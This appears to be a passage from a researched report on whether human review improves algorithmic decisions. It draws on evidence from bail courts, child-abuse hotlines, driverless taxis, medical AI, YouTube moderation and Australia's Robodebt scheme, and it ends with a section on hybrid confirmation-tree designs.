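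Participants usually had to answer using only what was on the screen. Nobody in the heart-sound experiment could examine the patient or ask for an ultrasound scan, and the recruiters couldn't phone an applicant's previous employer. In real work, the best response to a doubtful output is often to find out more, and a reviewer whose guesses are no better than the AI's may still know whom to ask. The experiments probably underrate reviewers in this respect.

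In other ways, the experiments may make reviewers look better than they would in practice. The AI was wrong on 30% of the mammograms used to test the readers and on at least 10% of the heart sounds in every block. An AI in use at a hospital might be wrong on 1% of cases, and people are more likely to miss rare targets. Participants also work for only an hour or two, know they are being studied, and don't have other patients waiting.

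Short experiments can't show what happens over years. Recruiters with the 75% AI got better at working with it within a few dozen applications, so doctors might learn a great deal about an AI's weaknesses in six months. They might also lose the skill to notice its errors, as the Polish endoscopists may have done. Nobody knows which effect matters more, but it probably depends on whether reviewers ever find out that they were wrong.

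The AI in the experiments is also often out of date, partly because the 2026 update accepts only peer-reviewed papers, which can take a year or more to publish. People's performance with newer models is hard to predict, because translators did better with stronger models but consultants apparently didn't.

Most experiments also count every error equally. Agarwal and colleagues, however, inferred from the radiologists' recommendations that a typical radiologist regards a false alarm as about half as bad as a missed condition, and they used that ratio when they compared people with the AI.

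Finally, mistakes in an experiment harm no one and don't lead to lawsuits. Agarwal and colleagues offered some of their radiologists a chance to win $120 for accurate answers, which made no significant difference, but that incentive is not comparable to the threat of a malpractice suit. Fear of blame might make doctors check more carefully, or it might make them follow the AI because that is easier to defend in court.

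## Overrides in courts and child protection

When judges and social workers wrongly overrule an algorithm, real defendants and families bear the consequences. Court and agency records should therefore be good evidence on whether overrides help. But unlike laboratory data, they are missing some outcomes, because the official's decision determines which ones researchers can observe.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

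Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants until their trials and jails the other 20. The court later learns which of the 80 missed a hearing or committed another crime, but it never learns what the 20 would have done if released. If an algorithm would have released 70 of the judge's 80 and ten of the people the judge jailed, the court can't fully evaluate the algorithm's choices because it has no outcomes for those ten.

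Researchers call this the selective labels problem. They can't solve it by assuming the ten would have behaved like released defendants with the same risk score. The judge may have detained them for a reason the score leaves out, such as a threat to a witness, and then they are probably riskier than their scores suggest. If the judge had no good reason, they may be no riskier than others with the same score.

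### Bail judges and the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) examines bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm scores each defendant's risk and recommends release or detention, but the judge decides. The 2023 working paper, whose main results match the journal version's, covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

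Angelova and colleagues filled the gap in the records by using the court's rota, which sends similar defendants to judges who differ a lot in leniency. They started with the defendants whom the algorithm would release. One judge might release 80% of these people, another 90% and another 97%. For each judge, they plotted this release rate against the share of the released defendants who missed a hearing or were arrested again. They drew a line through the points and extended it to 100% to estimate how often these defendants would miss a hearing or be arrested again if the court released them all. Repeating this for different score cut-offs let them compare each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants.

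About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their choices raised the share of released defendants who got into trouble by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release. The other 10% beat the algorithm.

The finding about random choice is the least certain. Its margin of error runs from roughly 42% to 97% of judges. It also depends on an estimate that 14.7% of defendants would have got into trouble if the court had released everyone, compared with 15.9% of those it did release. This is odd because it implies that judges detained people who were, on average, safer than those they released. They may have, but the gap is small enough to be chance.

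The 90% figure is more reliable. When Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best case for judges beyond that, at least 87% still did worse than the algorithm. The figure was 91% when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, which addresses the possibility that judges cared more about serious crimes than missed hearings.

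These judges had little chance to learn anything the algorithm didn't take into account. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and they seldom asked the defendant questions. The report did contain some facts the score ignores, such as whether the defendant was homeless and whether a court officer thought they were a threat to somebody.

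### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion about a different algorithm in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (September 2025). In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether an arrested person must deposit money to get out of jail (cash bail) or can leave on a promise to return. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores the person's risk from their age and criminal history, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. In a randomised trial, the judge saw the PSA's output in about half of 1,891 cases.

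Randomisation solves part of the problem of unseen outcomes. Suppose 75 of every 100 people arrested would stay out of trouble if released. Nobody knows the actual number, but it should be about the same with and without the PSA, because chance decided which cases included it. If the judge releases 60 of these 75 people without the PSA and 63 with it, needless cash bail has fallen by three cases in every 100. The researchers can therefore measure how much the PSA changed the number of errors the judge made without knowing the total.

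The judge agreed with the PSA in about 70% of cases without seeing its recommendation and 75% after seeing it, according to counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues give in an earlier version of the paper. But seeing the recommendation did not clearly make the judge's decisions more accurate.

The trial had no group in which the PSA decided alone, so the researchers had to estimate how it would have done. Where the PSA recommended cash bail but the judge released the person, they could check whether that person was arrested again. Where the judge imposed cash bail on someone the PSA would have released, they couldn't check this, so they calculated the PSA's results under the best and worst assumptions. Even under the best assumptions, following the PSA would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge's own decisions. It wasn't clear whether the PSA would have released more or fewer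 people who went on to commit crimes.

So the comparison depends on how bad needless cash bail is relative to releasing someone who is then arrested for a new crime. If it is at least 1.78 times as bad, the judge clearly did better than the PSA would have. Below that, the data don't show which did better. The researchers tried relative weights from 0.01 to 100, and the PSA didn't clearly do better at any of them.

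When given the same information, the language model Llama 3 also recommended more needless cash bail than the judge imposed. This is weak evidence about current models, which are much stronger, though a stronger model would still have only the PSA's short list of facts. All the results are interim and cover about 40% of the trial's cases.

### Why the two bail studies disagree

Much of the disagreement probably arises because the studies held different things constant. In the Wisconsin data, the PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. An algorithm that recommends cash bail that much more often will usually also recommend it needlessly more often, even if it is as good as the judge at telling risky defendants from safe ones. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference by comparing each judge with an algorithm that released the same share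 of people.

If a judge and an algorithm release the same share of defendants, they can be compared without deciding how much weight to give needless detention. Suppose 20 of 100 defendants would get into trouble if released, and the judge and the algorithm each release 80. If 16 of the judge's 80 get into trouble, the judge has detained four risky people and 16 harmless ones. If only 12 of the algorithm's 80 do, it has detained eight risky people and 12 harmless ones. The algorithm has then released fewer risky people and detained fewer harmless ones.

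The Wisconsin trial tests the recommendations as they stand, including the chosen cut-off for cash bail. The other study tests only who is better at ranking defendants by risk. The Wisconsin result is more relevant to a county that plans to replace its judge with the PSA in its current form. If the county could choose its own cut-off, the second kind of test would be more useful, but nobody has published one for Dane County.

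The algorithms may also differ in quality. The mid-Atlantic city built its own algorithm, tested it on local defendants and has updated it several times. Angelova and colleagues found that a more sophisticated algorithm trained on the same facts would have beaten 95% of the judges.

The difference in outcomes measured is less likely to explain the disagreement. The published Wisconsin results cover new arrests, while the main measure used by Angelova and colleagues also includes missed hearings. But they got similar results when they counted arrests and missed hearings separately.

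The Wisconsin trial's result may also reflect one judge's abilities. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, point out that an earlier analysis of the trial covered a single judge. If judges there vary as much as those in the mid-Atlantic city, that judge could be one of the few who beat the algorithm, and a trial with a different judge might have produced the opposite result.

### When the risk score was wrong

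The evidence from child protection is more favorable to reviewers. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave the staff of its child-abuse hotline a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, based mainly on public records about the family. The call worker decides whether to send an investigator. If the tool puts a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, the worker can decide against an investigation only with a supervisor's approval.

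The county later discovered that the tool had sometimes shown wrong scores, mostly because its live database queries had returned zeros where the records held nonzero values. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and checked whether the workers had followed the wrong ones. Their data cover 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

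The workers were good at spotting scores that were too low, but less good at spotting scores that were too high. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent an investigator for almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the others. They sent one for 66% of all reports the tool flagged for mandatory investigation, and for 57% of those flagged by mistake.

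Even a correct score is only a prediction, so a worker who departed from a faulty score in the direction of the correct one may still have made the wrong decision about the child. The investigators' findings are somewhat reassuring. Among the reports with displayed scores between 11 and 15 that led to a visit, investigators opened a case for more than half of the families whose score was too low, and for 15% of the rest. The county has no such findings for families that nobody visited, so the selective labels problem applies here too.

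De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the workers' success partly to the information they had besides the tool's score. The workers heard the call themselves and could still look up the correct records in the county's database. They had also learned to read those records before the tool arrived. Workers hired later may never have had to learn this, and De-Arteaga and colleagues say nobody knows whether they would do as well.

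The same researchers checked the result with stronger statistical methods two years later. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) confirmed that workers were less likely to follow a wrong score, but found a slight automation bias when an override needed a supervisor's approval. It also found that the workers' decisions produced much smaller racial and economic disparities than the algorithm alone would have.

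The Allegheny study shows that reviewers can limit the damage when software breaks, as the doctors in the heart-sound experiment partly did. This is some evidence against Green's general doubt that officials can oversee algorithms. It doesn't show that the workers would improve on a tool that worked properly.

A study of sentencing in Maryland, which De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, found that judges responded to faulty advice in a more lopsided way. When officials had miscalculated the recommended sentence for a violent offence, judges tended to follow recommendations that were too lenient and discount those that were too harsh.

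### A trial of giving workers the score

Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, in an American county. Teams of about five social workers there meet each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For a random set of families, the team could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years. According to the latest version of the paper, from February 2026, the teams looked at the score in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

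In the group with the score, 21% fewer children later went to hospital with an injury. The teams got better at picking out children at risk of harm, whatever their score, without investigating more families overall or high-scoring children more often. Notes from the meetings suggest that the teams with the score didn't have to search through a family's history, so they talked more about what had changed and what the caller was alleging now. The gains came mainly from complicated reports, including those where the team had said it was unsure.

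Hospital records solve one part of the measurement problem, because they cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families. But an investigation may prevent an injury, so when a low-scoring child's family is investigated and the child stays safe, the records can't show whether the child would have been safe otherwise.

The county couldn't legally or practically let the algorithm decide alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated the result in two ways. They calculated limits on how well the score could have done without the teams, and they tested whether the teams would have done better by relying on it a little more, as they would have to if the county required an investigation above a certain score. On both estimates, teams using the score probably did better than the algorithm alone would have, and were fairer to Hispanic and low-income families.

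This is synergy, which the pooled laboratory experiments seldom found, but the algorithm was at a disadvantage because it predicted which children would enter foster care, while the teams were trying to decide which children an investigation would help. Another investigation may add little for a high-risk child whom a social worker already visits every week. An algorithm trained to predict the benefit of an investigation might do better alone, but it would be hard to train because nobody can observe the same child both with and without an investigation. Judges setting bail in the mid-Atlantic city, by contrast, must by law consider only the risk of misconduct, which is what the algorithm predicts.

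Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, describe a second randomised trial, which covered 4,752 reports over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a risk score provided foster care or services to more of the highest-risk children, and the children had fewer later reports of maltreatment. These supervisors seem to have followed the score more closely than the teams in Grimon and Mills's trial. The result supports giving supervisors the score, but it doesn't show what would happen without the supervisors.

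### Which officials improve on the algorithm

To find out what set the better judges apart, Angelova and colleagues divided the 62 judges into two groups. The better group contains every judge whose estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so it probably includes some who don't outperform the algorithm. Overall, misconduct under the better group was 1.5 percentage points lower than under the algorithm, while misconduct under the weaker group was 3.5 points higher.

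The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar scores. They also gave similar weight to the facts that the algorithm uses. They differed mainly in how they used other information. The weaker judges were more likely than the better ones to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither is a strong sign of risk. They were also more willing to release people about whom a court officer had noted a serious concern, which is a strong sign of risk.

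The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts, even though the new defendants had no connection to that case. The better judges' release rate barely changed after such cases.

In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones said they gave less weight to a defendant's race and more to mental health, drug use and money. They were also more likely to order supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems, while the weaker judges more often required money for release. This complicates the claim that the better judges are better at predicting, because they may be improving outcomes by ordering treatment that keeps some defendants out of trouble. An algorithm that only recommends release or detention wouldn't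 improve outcomes in that way.

The child-protection workers had some of the same advantages. They had information that the score left out, and in Grimon and Mills's trial they knew which facts the score used. Knowing this should have helped them avoid the radiologists' mistake of counting the same evidence twice. They also discussed each case as a team, whereas a bail judge decides alone. None of these studies varied these conditions separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributes, or how much depends on the person.

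Pressure to decide well doesn't seem to produce better overrides. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote, but misconduct hardly changed. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received a recommendation in some cases but not in others. A recommendation to be lenient raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright thinks recommendations may change the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge who releases someone against the algorithm's advice may expect more of the blame if that person commits a crime.

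These effects may be stronger in some courts than others. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviewed the research on algorithms in criminal courts and concluded that they have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

A court would get little help from CVs in picking out the better judges in advance. Experience, gender, race, politics, a law degree and a past job as a prosecutor didn't predict which group a judge belonged to, and neither did how often the judge overrode the algorithm. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but this was the only one of eight traits with a clear effect, so it could well be chance.

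A judge's past results are a better guide to how they will do against the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and compared the results for the 54 judges with at least 100 cases in each. The correlation between the halves was 0.64 after an adjustment for chance variation. Judges predicted from their early cases to do one point worse than the algorithm did about 0.7 points worse, on average, in their later cases.

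This is enough to show that some judges are better than the algorithm, but most estimates for individual judges are too uncertain to identify which ones. A court would also need many recorded outcomes and a rota that gives judges similar cases. It could not assess a new judge this way until that judge had decided bail for a few hundred people.

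## What happened when people were taken out

The bail judges and hotline staff stayed in place, so researchers had to estimate how the algorithms would have done without them. In a few fields, companies and governments have taken people out. Those cases should give a more direct answer, but the organisation has usually changed something else at the same time, or never measured how well the old arrangement worked.

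### Waymo's crash rates

Driverless taxis are by far the largest case. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, or 82% fewer. They also had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone.

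The gap depends on the kind of crash. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with another vehicle at an intersection, and Waymo's cars had 15. For injury crashes with pedestrians, the figures are 93 and 7. The gap is much smaller for rear-end injury crashes, at 169 and 88, and a car can do little about a driver who hits it from behind.

Waymo did this analysis itself, although it uses crash reports that companies must file with the regulator, and it publishes the data. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, published an independent check. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even tiny bumps, so the researchers read descriptions of 736 incidents involving several companies' cars and judged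 whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Counting doubtful cases, 22% met this standard. These included 64 crashes of driverless Waymos, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

Both analyses find a large reduction overall, but they disagree about individual cities.

| | Waymo: injury crashes, to June 2026 | Teoh and colleagues: crashes worth reporting to police, 2021–2024 |
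|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | −84% | +3% |
| All areas studied | −82% | −68% |

The Austin figure from Teoh and colleagues rests on two Waymo crashes, so it means very little. In San Francisco, part of the difference between the two analyses comes from what each counts, since Teoh and colleagues' own figures put injury crashes there 76% below the human rate. The human benchmarks for the city also differ, with Waymo using 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and Teoh and colleagues using 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes, and it adds an estimate of unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area and don't adjust for unreported crashes. Waymo's adjustments are reasonable, but they make the reduction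 look larger.

Several other things could make the cars look safer than they are. Nearly half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. Nearly half of the crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, and nobody has the mileage figures needed to correct for this. Waymo's cars are also newer than most, but a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which Swiss Re produced with Waymo, addresses this. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers in general and 90% lower than for people driving the latest cars.

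The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, which makes it much easier to beat than a sober, attentive driver would be. Teoh and colleagues defend it as a comparison with how people actually drive, which is probably what matters to a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis.

None of these problems looks big enough to explain the whole difference. Waymo's cars almost certainly crash less than the average driver on the streets where they operate. But this compares AI working alone with people working alone, so it doesn't show what happens when a company removes a person who was supervising the AI. To measure that, researchers would need crash rates for the same cars with and without a safety driver, and Waymo publishes mileage only for the cars without one. In 2017, Teoh and Kidd found that Google's self-driving cars, which carried test drivers, crashed 64% less than other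 cars. That is close to the 68% for driverless Waymos, but the roads and the software were different.

Waymo is also the company that did best. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023, the same month that one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Most of Waymo's rivals publish little or no mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files federal crash reports, but it compares only the mix of crash types, so it can't show whether the other companies' cars crash less often than people do.

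### Tesla with and without a monitor

Tesla's robotaxis come closest to providing the missing comparison. They carried a safety monitor, an employee who watched the car and could step in, until Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles until about then, or one every 57,000 miles. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counted 24 crashes without a monitor in nearly 2 million miles to the end of September, or roughly one every 80,000 miles. Motorhead is a newsletter critical of Tesla, but it takes its counts from federal crash reports.

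On these figures, the cars crashed slightly less often after Tesla removed the monitors, but that doesn't show that the monitors did harm. The difference is small enough to be chance, the earlier mileage is an estimate, and Tesla had time to improve its software and could choose where to remove monitors first.

Driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, so Motorhead thinks the cars are getting worse. But the fleet was also growing fast. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports Tesla's mileage as of July. If both mileage figures are right, most of the driving came later, and crashes per mile probably fell. Tesla's phrase "zero notable incidents" doesn't help either, since Motorhead counts six driverless crashes in May and June alone.

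Fortune also compared the cars that carried monitors with ordinary drivers, and found that the cars crashed four times as often by one benchmark and eight times as often by another. The higher figure assumes that Americans crash once every 500,000 miles, which seems to count crashes rather than crashed cars. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. Waymo, which warns against this mistake, gives a national rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Tesla's cars crashed at about five times that rate. Even this multiple is probably too high, because drivers leave many crashes unreported and the national rate includes easy motorway driving.

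The reports also contain little information about fault. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*, the automated system wasn't to blame for most of the early crashes. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, notes that Tesla's newer Cybercab service had eight crashes in its first two months. Without the mileage, we can't calculate a crash rate from that number.

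### The people who moved to remote assistance

Driverless-car companies replaced the person in the driver's seat with people who help the cars remotely. When a Waymo's software has low confidence about how to proceed, it can request advice from a remote assistant, who doesn't steer the car. Waymo said in February 2026 that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drove over four million miles a week. They work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Only a US-based team that deals with crashes and other safety incidents can move a stopped car.

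These figures imply about 340 miles of driving for each hour of an assistant's time, far more than a taxi driver covers in an hour. But the cars could still need help often. If each request took one minute to answer, 70 people could answer one for every six miles the fleet drove.

All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to say how often their remote staff step in, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The truck company Aurora answered that the frequency "varies" (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). May Mobility told the senator that such numbers weren't comparable between companies and could mislead. Perhaps they could, but a company whose cars seldom needed help would have a good reason to publish its numbers.

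Without that number, it is hard to say how much of Waymo's safety record is due to the software, because the crash rates are for cars supported by remote assistants. Unlike safety drivers, these assistants mostly wait until the car requests help, so if the software makes a mistake with high confidence, nobody may look at it.

Markey's office objects that half of Waymo's remote assistants work overseas, where they need only a local driving licence and signals take 250 milliseconds to reach them, compared with 150 for staff in the United States. The licensing objection seems stronger, because a short delay matters less if a car can wait safely for an answer. Aurora says its trucks must be able to pull over if no answer comes. In the Austin school-bus case, the problem was a wrong answer, though nobody has ruled out delay as a factor.

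Tesla's remote staff can also drive the car, at up to 10 mph. Motorhead counts five crashes while they were driving. In one, from July 2025, the car wouldn't move forward and the monitor on board asked for help. The remote operator then accelerated, turned left and drove up a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph (Electrek, 2026).

The operator caused that crash in the ordinary sense, since the car would otherwise have stayed where it was. But in at least four of the five cases, the software had stopped or couldn't continue before the operator took over. Bainbridge made the same complaint about automated plants, where people are left with whatever the designers couldn't automate. Tesla's operators also have to drive remotely. Tesla doesn't publish how often they drive without crashing, so nobody can tell whether they drive badly.

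Crash rates leave out other failures too. During a blackout in San Francisco, hundreds of Waymos stalled in intersections and blocked emergency vehicles, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. In Austin, a police officer responding to a mass shooting had to leave the scene to move a Waymo. Human drivers also block roads, but they don't all stop at once for the same reason, and an officer can tell them to move.

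### Medicine without case-by-case approval

One of the studies in the JAMA essay took doctors out of a routine decision. Medical Economics reports that patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose physicians adjusted it. The second figure is only a lower bound because at least half of the physician group hadn't reached the right dose when the trial ended at eight weeks.

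Ashwin Nayak and colleagues at Stanford published the trial in 2023. It had only 32 patients. A smart speaker asked patients for their blood-sugar readings and told them how much insulin to take, following dosing rules that clinicians had set beforehand. The clinicians had also set instructions for dangerously low or high readings, but they no longer approved each dose change.

The AI's main advantage was probably that it could adjust the dose every few days, while a physician may not see the patient for weeks. A nurse who phoned every morning and applied the same rules might have done just as well, at much greater cost. The trial showed that waiting for the doctor was slow, but it had no group in which a clinician approved each of the AI's changes, so it didn't test whether doctors would have made the AI's advice worse.

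Utah went further in January 2026, when it began a pilot in which software from the start-up Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions without a doctor approving each one. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes riskier ones such as addictive painkillers. Doctors were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software worked alone. Doctronic reported that its AI had chosen the same treatment as physicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. That is somewhat reassuring, but agreement with doctors can't show that patients do better without them, and urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions. A better test would compare the number of harmful renewals with and without a doctor's approval.

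The best evidence from breast screening comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of more than 105,000 women in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial, an AI scored each scan, and only the riskiest still went to two radiologists, while the rest went to one. The radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, and they found 29% more cancers with about the same rate of false alarms. Results published in January 2026 showed that cancers found between screenings were no more common than when two radiologists read every scan.

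That is strong evidence that most scans didn't need a second reader, but a radiologist still read every scan, so the trial can't show that the first reader was unnecessary. The radiologists in the AI group also saw the AI's marks on suspicious areas, so the trial added help while removing a reader.

Software has read some medical images without a clinician for years. In 2018, US regulators authorised a system that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result by itself. Patients who test positive see an eye specialist, who can correct a false alarm. A patient whom the system wrongly clears may not find out until the next screening.

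### YouTube in 2020

In March 2020, YouTube suddenly sent most of its reviewers home because of the pandemic, for reasons unrelated to accuracy, and let its software take down more videos without waiting for human review.

Between April and June 2020, YouTube removed 11.4 million videos, compared with 6.1 million in the previous three months. According to YouTube's own figures, appeals roughly doubled, from about 166,000 to 325,000, and the share that succeeded rose from a quarter to a half. YouTube restored about 160,000 videos, nearly four times as many as before. In September it told the *Financial Times* that it was bringing back more reviewers.

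Reviewers had probably been preventing mistakes, but these figures don't prove it. YouTube said it had also chosen to remove too much rather than leave harmful videos up, especially where videos involved violent extremism or might endanger children. In signal detection terms, the company became more willing to remove videos just as it lost the people who could tell which ones deserved it. The effects of these two changes can't be separated using the figures, and people may also have uploaded different videos during lockdown.

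The appeals don't give the true error rate, either. The restored videos were about 1.4% of all removals, up from 0.7%, but uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of removals. Some of the unappealed removals must have been mistakes, and many were surely spam. Appeals also don't show how many harmful videos the software left up.

### Robodebt

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme did far more damage with much simpler software. From 2016 it compared what people on benefits said they had earned with their income in tax records, and sent them a bill if the two didn't match. Benefits depended on a person's income each fortnight, but the tax records gave totals for longer periods, often a whole year. If the person didn't supply better information, the system spread the total evenly over the fortnights.

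Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and truthfully claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging spreads that income across all 26 fortnights of the year, at A$1,000 each. The student then appears to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming to have no income, and so to owe the government money.

Before Robodebt, staff investigated income mismatches and could ask the employer for payroll records. Robodebt dropped most of that work and left people to disprove the debts with payslips that might be years old. Cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

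The loss of human checks was only part of the cause. Somebody who looked at the student's payslips would have cancelled the debt. But the law required evidence of what people had earned in each fortnight, which an average doesn't provide, so averaging would have been just as unlawful with a person approving every bill. In an early phase from 2015, staff handled cases themselves and still used averages.

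The judge who approved a settlement in 2021 said the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of that. Some of those people may have owed money, so these figures don't show how many errors the old checks would have caught.

In its July 2023 report, a Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging didn't fit the law, and that the proposal sent to cabinet omitted the warning. In 2017, members of an appeals tribunal began cancelling debts because averages proved nothing. A challenge to these rulings might have set a public precedent, but the department didn't bring one and kept using averages until November 2019. The commission recommended that people have a clear way to get automated government decisions reviewed.

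### Why some removals went better

A patient on insulin knows by the next morning whether the dose was too high. Waymo usually learns of a crash at once, and federal rules require it to report the serious ones. The Australian department could go years without finding out that a debt was false, because many people paid or gave up. Quick feedback isn't always enough, as Waymo's trouble with school buses shows, but without it an organisation can't tell that it has something to fix.

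The better cases also had something to compare the results with. Waymo can compare its crash rates with those of human drivers, and the Swedish trial had a group of women whose scans went to two radiologists. YouTube could see that the share of appeals that succeeded had doubled since the previous quarter. Robodebt's main measure was how much money it would save, and a false debt that somebody paid counted as much as a real one.

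A narrow task helps when people are removed, but it isn't enough. The insulin system applied a few rules to one drug, and Waymo kept its cars to streets it had prepared for. Robodebt's calculation was at least as narrow, since it only divided a number by 26. It failed because the result wasn't what the law required, which more accurate division would not have fixed.

This evidence comes from a handful of cases, and careful organisations tend to do several of these things together, so it's hard to say which matters most. The contrast between YouTube and Robodebt suggests that letting people appeal isn't enough. Both allowed appeals, but YouTube learned from them and brought reviewers back within about six months, while the Australian department repeatedly lost cases and kept sending out the same bills.

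## Ways of arranging human review that change the result

Radiologists in the Swedish breast-screening trial did much less reading, but at least one radiologist still looked at each scan. Arguments about human review tend to leave out arrangements like this. They compare an AI working alone with a person who sees the AI's answer and may change it. A person and an AI can also answer separately or handle different cases, and in some tests these arrangements did better than both of the usual options.

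### A second person instead of advice

The hybrid confirmation tree hides the AI's answer from the people judging the case. One person and the AI decide independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie.

If each person is right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and their mistakes are unrelated, the first person and the AI disagree in a share of cases equal to

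*d* = *h*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *h*)*a*

and the share of final answers that are right is *ha* + *hd*.

In a hypothetical clinic with 1,000 yes-or-no cases, doctors are right 80% of the time and an AI is right 90% of the time. One doctor and the AI each judge every case, and they are both right in 720 cases and both wrong in 20. A second doctor decides the 260 cases where they disagree and gets 208 right. The clinic gets 928 right answers, compared with 900 for the AI alone and 800 for one doctor alone. This takes 1,260 human decisions, 260 more than if one doctor had handled every case.

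Berger and colleagues compared the tree with showing people the AI's advice, using ten existing datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The tree was more accurate on all ten, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. The smallest gain, on judging whether beer reviews were positive, could easily be due to chance. The tree needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, so some of its advantage may come from using more human judgement.

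Berger and colleagues simulated the confirmation tree by pairing answers that people had given without AI, so nobody in these studies worked in one. In a real clinic, the second doctor would know that the case was disputed, and the first might take less care because a colleague could correct a mistake.

The clinic example is also too optimistic in assuming that mistakes are unrelated. In the ten datasets, tie-breakers were right 71% of the time when the AI was right and 47% of the time when it was wrong. At those rates, the clinic's second doctors would settle about 165 of the 260 disagreements correctly, for a total of 885 right answers, which is fewer than the AI would get alone.

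The tree is still better than giving one doctor the AI's advice. If that doctor responded to disagreement as people in the data did, they would finish with about 845 right answers, correcting 64 of the AI's 100 errors but changing 119 of its 900 right answers to wrong ones. The tree would correct only 38 errors, but it does better overall because it would change only 52 right answers to wrong ones. If an uncorrected AI error did more than about two and a half times as much harm as a wrong override, the clinic would do better with the advised doctor.

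A clinic could partly offset this by adjusting the AI. If missing a cancer is the main danger, the clinic can set the AI to flag scans as suspicious even when it calculates a low probability of cancer. At the extreme, the AI flags every scan, and a patient gets the all-clear only if two people independently give it.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) also compared the tree with a majority vote of three people. In six datasets, the tree was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate than the vote and used 28% to 44% fewer human decisions, but it was less accurate than the AI alone in all six. In theory, the tree can beat both the AI and the human vote, but mainly when the AI is only slightly better than the people and they tend to make different mistakes.

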